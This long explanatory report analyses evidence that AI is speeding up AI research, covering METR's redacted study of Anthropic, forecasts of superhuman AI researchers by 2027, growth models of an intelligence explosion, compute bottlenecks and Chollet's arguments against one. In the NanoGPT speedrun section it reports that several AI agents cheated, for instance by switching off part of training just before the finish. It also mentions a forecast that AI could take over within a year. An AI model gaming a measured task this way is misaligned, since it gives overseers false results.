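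Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that its original report ran to about 100 pages. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of how well training is going, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than they should on a question this important.

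Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what is driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

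His argument is strongest for details of training methods. It is weaker for summary figures, such as how much faster algorithms have been improving, because these would help outsiders check METR's conclusion and probably give rivals less to copy. Rivals could still learn from them how much improvement is possible.

METR also disclosed some reasons to question its independence. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR hadn't reached a conclusion on that question, and dropping the check doesn't affect the acceleration estimate.

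Even with complete access, AECI would still cover only tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. In METR's broader tests later in November, models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. Many of the benchmarks in AECI are also close to saturation, so the newest models' scores depend on fewer and fewer tests.

METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal. If the normal rate was 20 points a year instead of 15, a rate of 29 points would be 1.45 times normal. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.36.

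Other errors could make the estimate too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and it notes that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. Automating more research tasks could also speed up progress. METR found no evidence that a lack of data, computing power or better algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and is not confident that it found them all.

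### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic published its own estimates before METR finished. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. It estimated 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because METR also included results from newer unreleased models.

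Anthropic was more cautious in its public risk report in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

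METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's public statement could have been literally accurate, but readers wouldn't have learned from it how close to twofold the company thought the acceleration was.

Anthropic uses this number in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when more capable AI requires stronger safeguards. The company reaches a threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. In the document it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

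Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the policy's threshold has already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted report. Her reading is plausible, because METR's central estimate is about two and the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. But METR's range includes values well below two. The policy also uses the fastest earlier rate as its baseline, so her case is weaker if METR's baseline period was unusually slow.

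METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more tentative. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. In September it reported that the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in the ratings could affect the trend. The share will reach 100% in about February 2028 if it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, but will pass 90% a year earlier if the odds instead keep growing by the same factor.

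On 6 September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet its agents still needed help with most tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's milestone and Anthropic's acceleration factor measure different things. An AI research intern could save many researchers time without doubling the company's pace, if experiments or decisions by senior staff still hold up the work. A company could also double its pace with AI that only assists people, which is what Anthropic's researchers describe.

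### Why the AI Futures Project now expects 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's study, moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts much earlier. Lifland and colleagues estimate that an acceleration of 1.7 from AI in November 2026 is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November.

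Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. All of the forecasters now think one will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments choose to slow development substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's study was the largest reason for the change, though they also considered other evidence.

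Lifland and colleagues supported their new forecast with several simple extrapolations and a revised use of their full model.

| Method | What the forecasters assume | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgement about which experiments to run keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift | Employees' estimates of their own speed-up keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
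| Automation levels | Anthropic's ratings of how much research AI does continue on trend | late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each ECI point keeps adding more to research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

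The research-taste method gives its later date when uncertainty about its settings is included. Its earlier date comes from the recent pace alone, because the method assumes no further acceleration. For uplift per index point, the date is December if employees' past estimates were accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, since its contribution would then be growing faster.

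The full model gives the earliest date because it includes the effects of further automation. Its surviving simulations also usually start with AI that has better research judgement. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because most simulations that passed only the first test had been growing faster than that.

The forecast dates are close together, but the methods behind them are far from independent. Several depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's measures of its own research. If a late benefit from reinforcement learning explains most of Anthropic's acceleration, several of the forecasts will be too early for the same reason.

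The forecasters may also have put too much weight on the figure of 1.7. A prior probability of 4% means odds of 1 to 24, so METR's result would raise it to 50% only if that result were 24 times as likely if AI is speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 as if it isn't. If the result were 10 times as likely, the probability would rise to 29%. METR's study probably doesn't justify a ratio of 24 on its own, because METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3.

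This calculation, however, assumes the old model was sound. Lifland and colleagues now doubt that model and have looked for reasons it was wrong, but have reached no firm conclusions. Someone who already suspected that it was too conservative would have started well above 4%. The filtered model is harder to defend, because it keeps only the rare simulations that matched the result and leaves the rest of a doubtful model unchanged. The forecasters published the update quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

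Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how quickly further research gets harder, which METR's measurement of the present pace can't show.

### Whether the findings were news

Other people have also shortened their timelines. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

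Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks much of the evidence was available earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had said AI was speeding up their research, and Anthropic had already published its estimates of 1.5 and 1.7. He changed his own forecast only slightly after METR's study. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

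He is right that someone who had believed Anthropic's estimate of 1.7 should have learned little from one of 1.9. But many forecasters had not expected a figure that high. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Forecasters also had reason to distrust Anthropic's figures, since the company was preparing to sell shares and could benefit from appearing to move quickly. METR's study should matter more to these forecasters, because outsiders examined the company's records and reached a similar number. It is still weaker evidence than a separate measurement, because Anthropic supplied both the data and the index.

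## Whether diminishing returns stop the feedback loop

An intelligence explosion requires the pace of AI progress to keep rising, so Anthropic could improve its models at twice the old pace for years without causing one. Better AI researchers speed up progress, but new ideas get harder to find, which slows it. The economist Charles Jones published a model of these two effects in 1995, and most people who argue about an intelligence explosion now use some version of it.

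### The growth model

In the model, A stands for software efficiency, which doubles when a company can train an equally good AI model with half the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the time it takes to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

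In the model, efficiency grows as follows:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here R is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast, because the researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same team makes progress half as fast each time A doubles.

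The ratio of these two effects, r = λ/β, is called the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times A doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R doubles too. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate θ × A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. The table shows three cases with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes six months.

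| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.89 times | the same | 1.35 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 2 months | 6 months | 7 years |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 3 years | 5 years | 27 years |

At r = 1.2, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 55 months. Nobody expects infinite efficiency, so the model must break down before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that economic models make this kind of growth look easier than it is because they neglect the time AI needs to complete each cycle of the feedback loop. Growth can't approach a vertical line unless that time rapidly approaches zero. If training and testing a successor always takes at least a month, progress could still be faster than exponential, with each generation improving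 on the last by a larger factor, but the curve would never become vertical.

A value of r below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Suppose AI takes over all research at once, and the company runs enough copies to increase research effort 100-fold. At r = 0.7, the first doubling of software efficiency then takes about two days instead of six months, and the first ten take about three months. Progress does slow, and the twentieth doubling takes 17 months, but by then software is hundreds of thousands of times as efficient. So r determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but how much happens before it slows also depends on the size of the initial jump in research effort.

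### Why partial automation sets a higher bar

AI doesn't yet do all the research, and if the number of human researchers stays fixed, research effort rises more slowly than A. In the simplest version, R grows in proportion to A^s, where s is AI's share of the contribution to research. The condition for acceleration then becomes r × s > 1. If AI's share is 50%, r would have to exceed 2, and if it is 80%, r would have to exceed 1.25. If r is 1.2, progress can't sustain its own acceleration until AI's share passes 83%.

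This version assumes that extra AI work can partly make up for a shortage of human work, but often it can't. If only people can decide which experiments to run, a thousand extra AI programs add little while they wait for those decisions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) analyses the case in which research tasks can't easily replace one another. Research capacity then grows only as fast as the effective computing power available to AI grows or as fast as AI takes over tasks that only people could do, whichever is slower.

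For example, let λ be 1 and β be 0.8, so that r is 1.25 and full automation would lead to an explosion. Suppose each doubling of A lets AI take over enough tasks that the same staff can support 1.5 times as much research. That is too little to offset the growing difficulty, so each doubling takes 1.16 times as long as the last. If the same staff can instead support 1.9 times as much research after each doubling, the next one takes 0.92 times as long. Progress can therefore accelerate before AI does everything, as long as AI keeps taking over the remaining human tasks fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tasks that are hard to automate, but only from indirect evidence.

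How close AI companies are to full automation depends on whether we count the tasks AI helps with or only those it completes alone. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, points out that by Anthropic's ratings, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none of them autonomously. People therefore still contribute to almost every task, and their part could delay the rest even if it takes few hours.

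AI may also improve some parts of the software much more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed to 55% of the original amount, and making it infinitely efficient reduces the total to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because AI can't improve the remaining part. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with inventing new model designs.

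### What past research shows about r

The best-known evidence of diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) summarises their finding as rising research effort and falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. For example, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

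This finding shows only that β is above zero, though people often cite it as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. Chip density doubled roughly 20 times over the period, about once every two years, while research effort doubled just over four times. That makes r about 5 for chips, far above the threshold. A feedback loop in which chips designed better chips with no other inputs would have exploded, even though each doubling was harder than the one before. Diminishing returns would stop the loop for AI only if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

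For software, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of ways to estimate how research effort turns into ideas. It suggests that software progress, like progress in other industries, would slow down if the number of human researchers stayed fixed. This finding also leaves open whether r is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both rates have been fairly steady. They estimate that research effort has roughly tripled each year, based on growth at leading companies of two- to threefold a year in staff and about 3.3-fold in computing power. Estimates of software progress vary far more. The table converts the ones they collected into values of r.

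| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training, earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

If research effort only doubled each year, every value of r would be 1.6 times as high. The plausible range therefore runs from about 0.4 to more than 3, and 1 lies well inside it.

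The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a rough check on the highest estimate, that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. On Epoch's data, doubling a model's training compute raises its score by about 4.5 points. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which should add 9 to 10 points a year. If software efficiency also tripled each year and had the same effect as extra compute, the index would rise by 16 to 18 points a year. If efficiency grew tenfold, it would rise by 24 or 25. The index has actually risen by 14 or 15 points a year, so the tenfold estimate looks too high. This check could be misleading, because larger models also tend to be newer, and the 4.5 points may include some gains from better software.

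Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. The 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* agrees but warns that this finding relies on limited data and simplified models. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising costs don't settle whether diminishing returns would stop the feedback loop, because they are compatible with an r of 0.7, 1.2 or 5.

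All these estimates come from periods when people did most of the research, and AI researchers may have a different λ. Copies of one model are likely to have many of the same ideas, so they may duplicate more work than people do. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds little ability to solve harder ones, with gains that diminish quickly and may stop altogether. If λ were half as large for AI as for people and β stayed the same, r would also halve, so an estimate of 1.2 would become 0.6. Duplication matters less if better software mainly makes each AI researcher smarter instead of adding copies.

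### When research also needs computing power

The growth model treats research as a single kind of effort, but testing an idea about AI usually means training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and 90% for experiments and other training that didn't feed directly into its products. If AI supplies far more ideas but the number of chips stays fixed, ideas may have to wait to be tested.

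Economists describe such limits with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on research labour L and computing power for experiments K,

R = [½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is near zero, a company needs both in fixed proportions. If σ is below 1 and K is fixed at 1, R can't exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)), however much labour is added. The table shows how much research effort rises when only labour increases.

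| Increase in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 100-fold | 2-fold | 6-fold | 10-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 2-fold | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| Unlimited | 2-fold | 32-fold | no ceiling |

With σ at 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could at most double research effort, and most of that gain would come from the first tenfold increase in labour. With σ at about 0.83, the limit rises to 32 times the original effort, though even a thousandfold increase in labour reaches only a third of that. A fairly small change in σ therefore turns a minor speed-up into one that could transform the field within months.

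The bottleneck also affects whether the loop can sustain itself. At σ = 1 with equal weights, research effort grows with the square root of labour, so r must exceed 2, as it must when AI's share of research is 50%. At any σ below 1, extra labour adds less and less as it becomes plentiful, so acceleration eventually stops no matter how high r is, unless something else relieves the shortage of experiments.

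In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their method relies on changes in the price of computing power relative to that of researchers. If that relative price halves, a company with a σ of 2 should quadruple its ratio of computing power to researchers, while one with a σ of 0.5 should raise it only 1.4-fold.

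They fitted two versions of the production function and got conflicting answers. When they counted computing power directly, labour seemed able to replace it easily (σ above 1). In the other version, they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If a company has ten times as many chips but each experiment also needs ten times as many, it can run no more experiments than before. In this version labour could hardly replace computing power, which would rule out an explosion on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair given that the data cover only four companies and a single decade.

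Much therefore depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. If they do, better software eases the shortage of computing power, because an experiment that needs half as much can run twice as often on the same chips. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in research from 2025 that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that past software improvements helped large models more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, a model's ability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is software quality and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless the company gets more chips.

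Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI suddenly improved, because both have many problems that can be solved through persistence. AI may therefore get better at finding research ideas, but testing those ideas often requires training another model, which checking a mathematical proof does not. The sudden progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that AI research can overcome a shortage of computing power.

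Better evidence would come from experiments inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. They also suggest a cheaper alternative, which is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, σ is low.

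### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a small area of AI research with an unusually complete record of costs and results. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that 82 improvements, starting in May 2024, cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up.

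METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours per 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors said most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR calls the cost figure very uncertain.

The figures may also be a sign of diminishing returns. A 33-fold speed-up equals about 350 successive gains of 1%, which would cost almost $900,000 at $2,500 each. But METR estimates that all the human work cost only $250,000. The early gains may have been much cheaper than the later ones, as the growth model predicts, or METR may have counted percentages differently.

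METR then gave AI agents up to $10,000 each for running costs and computing power, and started them from a version that people had already optimised 78 times. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%. Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. METR also calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. On larger budgets, the person would achieve more than the agent. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

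The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project, but he described most of them as adjustments to settings. Several agents also cheated, for instance by switching off part of the training just before the finish.

This should have been a favourable test for AI, because the goal is a single number, the experiments are cheap, and the results can be checked with a clock. The agents still ran out of good ideas sooner than people did, so in this test a lack of ideas held them back more than a lack of computing power. But the test is limited evidence about the present, because METR didn't include the models that came out that summer, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Its agents also worked alone, whereas AI companies mostly use agents together with people. The result suggests that fully automated research was still weak in early 2026, but we can learn little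 from it about how much faster researchers work with AI assistance.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues combine these pieces to estimate the whole loop. When software efficiency doubles, AI gains about 4.5 ECI points. If r is 1, as they assume, the loop sustains itself only if that gain also doubles research effort, which means effort must rise by about 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

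Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if they were right, each point added only 9% to their productivity. The loop would then have about 56% of the strength it needs.

Naam's estimate is much lower, at 0.1 to 0.2, because he thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the estimate links to Cunningham and colleagues' paper as its model, so they seem to disagree mostly about the numbers. If he shared their other inputs, his estimate would imply that 16 points of progress had multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6, instead of 4. But he also puts more weight on diminishing returns, which would lower r and allow a somewhat larger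 effect on research.

Naam's main evidence about how much AI contributes is OpenAI's record of agents at work. In the data he used in September, he found that the models completed only 86% of tasks under 15 minutes long without human help. That record may understate AI's contribution because it doesn't count the help AI gave on tasks it couldn't finish alone.

Cunningham and colleagues say the employees' 4-fold estimate is very likely too high. The median estimates in METR's survey of technical workers, 1.4 to 2 times as much value, give a loop strength of 0.14 to 0.28. That is close to Naam's range, although most of those workers don't do research at a leading AI company.

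METR's later study of Anthropic found that the pace had roughly doubled, which allows an estimate that relies less on employees' impressions. The table converts the acceleration that METR attributes to AI into loop strength. The conversion assumes that better software provides half of all AI progress, that λ and r are both 1, and that the effect built up over the same 16 points.

| Evidence | Increase in research effort | Loop strength | How much stronger it must become |
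|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of technical workers | 1.4–2 times | 0.14–0.28 | 3.6–7.3 times |
| Anthropic employees' estimate | 4 times | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| METR's study, low end (1.24) | 1.5 times | 0.16 | 6.3 times |
| METR's study, central (1.72) | 2.4 times | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| METR's study, high end (2.6) | 4.2 times | 0.58 | 1.7 times |

METR's central estimate falls between the two sides. The low end of METR's range supports Naam and the high end matches Cunningham and colleagues' figure, but the loop stays below the threshold in every row. By this calculation, Anthropic could have doubled its pace with a loop too weak to keep accelerating on its own.

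But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If AI contributed almost nothing until the last six points, the central estimate gives a loop strength of 0.97, almost at the threshold. METR concluded that AI's share of the acceleration had grown since late 2025. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to add more as AI improves, and Lifland and colleagues argue that this must have happened recently. The case for a loop near the threshold therefore depends on how suddenly AI became useful for research, which nobody outside the companies can measure well.

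The value of r matters just as much. If r is 2.1, the highest estimate in the earlier table, the employees' 4-fold figure would already give a loop strength of 1.2. If r is 0.8, even the high end of METR's range gives less than 0.5. Outsiders can learn almost nothing about r from METR's study, because Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress. A one-off gain, which *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists among the possible explanations of METR's finding, would raise the pace without strengthening the loop.

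Cunningham and colleagues offer another way to estimate AI's effect on research effort. They multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI by a measure of how much a smarter model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates of that measure range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, running AI would have to account for just over half of research spending to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even 100% would fall slightly short. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that went to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but that doesn't establish how large the share is, since it could have grown from 0.1% to 10%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking how much research spending goes to capital instead of staff, which would help to estimate the share that goes to running AI.

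Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists who wrote the paper, call their calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They think the most uncertain link is the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their result is a reason to doubt that the loop sustained itself in mid-2026. It is much weaker evidence about 2027, because doubling the loop's strength would be enough to make it sustain itself.

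### What Davidson's models add

Tom Davidson's toy model, which the AI Futures Project used in November, leads to superintelligence in about a year. As Lifland and colleagues describe it, this forecast applies only if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. The estimates by Naam and by Cunningham and colleagues address whether that condition holds, so the forecast doesn't contradict them.

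The toy model is therefore not evidence that an explosion will happen. A forecaster who thinks the condition has a 40% chance of holding should give the model's one-year forecast at most about that much weight. METR's study can change the starting speed a forecaster uses in such a model. In the growth model with r at 1.2, doubling the starting speed halves the time to every later milestone, so the first ten doublings take about a year and a half instead of three years. With r at 0.7, doubling the starting speed also halves these times, but each doubling still takes longer than the last.

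In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider what happens if AI also speeds up other technologies and the production of goods and services. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues explain that, in this mathematical framework, several loops can sustain acceleration together even if each is too weak to do so alone.

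A rough calculation suggests this could matter. Each year, AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled and ECI has risen about 15 points, so revenue has grown around 7.6% per point. If better AI caused all of that growth, and training compute rose in proportion to revenue, this loop would have a strength of about 0.48. Adding the 0.56 from the software loop gives 1.04, just over the threshold. Using METR's central estimate of 0.36 for the software loop instead gives 0.84. Both totals are probably too high, because companies also gain customers as people learn to use existing models. However, the totals leave out the extra computing power that revenue buys for experiments, which would raise them.

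This kind of acceleration needs a growing supply of chips, so it would not be an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. It would also be slower than a software-only loop, since companies would have to build data centres and power plants. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

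## Whether limits on intelligence rule out an explosion

Even if research keeps producing advances, the feedback loop could stop because intelligence has a maximum, or because extra intelligence stops being useful. Chollet made both arguments in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, two years before he published ARC-AGI-1. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. He cited the essay as *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, but its arguments can't support a claim that strong.

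### Whether intelligence is tied to a situation

Chollet's first premise is that no intelligence is general. He argues that human and octopus intelligence are each specialized for that animal's way of life, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He supports the premise with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

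That average includes worlds with no patterns to learn. Suppose someone sees two coin flips and must guess the third. If all eight sequences of three flips are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time. But if the coin has a fixed, unknown bias, a method that learns from earlier flips does better. Yudkowsky uses the example of Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails,

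chance of heads next = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at about two-thirds. It adapts to a coin with any bias, unlike a rule that always gives 73%. People are more general still. Someone who sees head, tail, tail over and over will soon predict every flip, whereas Laplace's rule only approaches a one-third chance of heads. The real world has regularities, so some methods can handle more of it than others, and the theorem gives no reason to put the upper limit at the human level. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that citing the theorem to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

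Chollet's own 2019 definition compares systems by how efficiently they learn across many tasks. Muehlhauser (2012) used a similar definition, which divides what an agent can achieve across domains by the resources it uses. Under either definition, one system can be more intelligent than another without being good at everything.

Chollet also points out that people with extraordinary IQs mostly live ordinary lives and don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all nearly alike. Einstein's was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, so his life tells us little about what such a brain could do. The smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that was no reason to conclude that people couldn't. This is a good answer to the claim that human geniuses mark the limit, but it doesn't establish that a much more intelligent system would be proportionately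 more powerful.

### How much of intelligence is culture

Chollet's second premise is that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. Children who grow up without human contact don't learn to speak, and a gifted person 10,000 years ago had no writing and few hard problems to learn from. He argues that building an AI takes a whole civilisation, so a single AI couldn't build a better one alone, just as a single person couldn't.

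This premise also weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, because part of our advantage over them comes from accumulated culture. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) uses "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for the wider ability to solve problems, for example with technology. People's techne has grown enormously since the last ice age, while their brains have hardly changed.

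Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the board game Go. People built up their knowledge of it over many generations, and no one could rediscover it all alone. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from records of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and became far better than any person in three days. Yudkowsky also argues that a large group can waste most of its combined brainpower, citing a chess game in which world champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters.

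The two examples don't show that a single system could replace science. Both come from games with fixed rules. AlphaGo Zero could play itself millions of times and always find out who had won, but a biologist can't get the result of a new experiment that way. Kasparov had also learned from centuries of other people's chess.

But Chollet's premise is weaker against a company full of AI researchers than against a lone machine. A new model starts with much of civilisation's written knowledge, and a company can run thousands of copies that share what they find. If intelligence comes mostly from culture, the copies could have their own culture, which would pass on discoveries much faster than schools do.

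### Whether self-improving systems grow in a straight line

Chollet's third premise is that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. Science, for example, produces better tools for doing science. Yet he judges that physics advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000, even with growing research effort. As knowledge accumulates, researchers need longer training and specialise more narrowly, and the slowest-improving part of the system holds back the rest. He concludes that such systems improve in a straight line or an S-shaped curve.

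Yudkowsky answers that world GDP has grown exponentially. This refutes the claim that no complex system can keep compounding, but exponential growth can be slow. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames bureaucracy and expects a single AI to avoid the problem, though he gives little support for that expectation.

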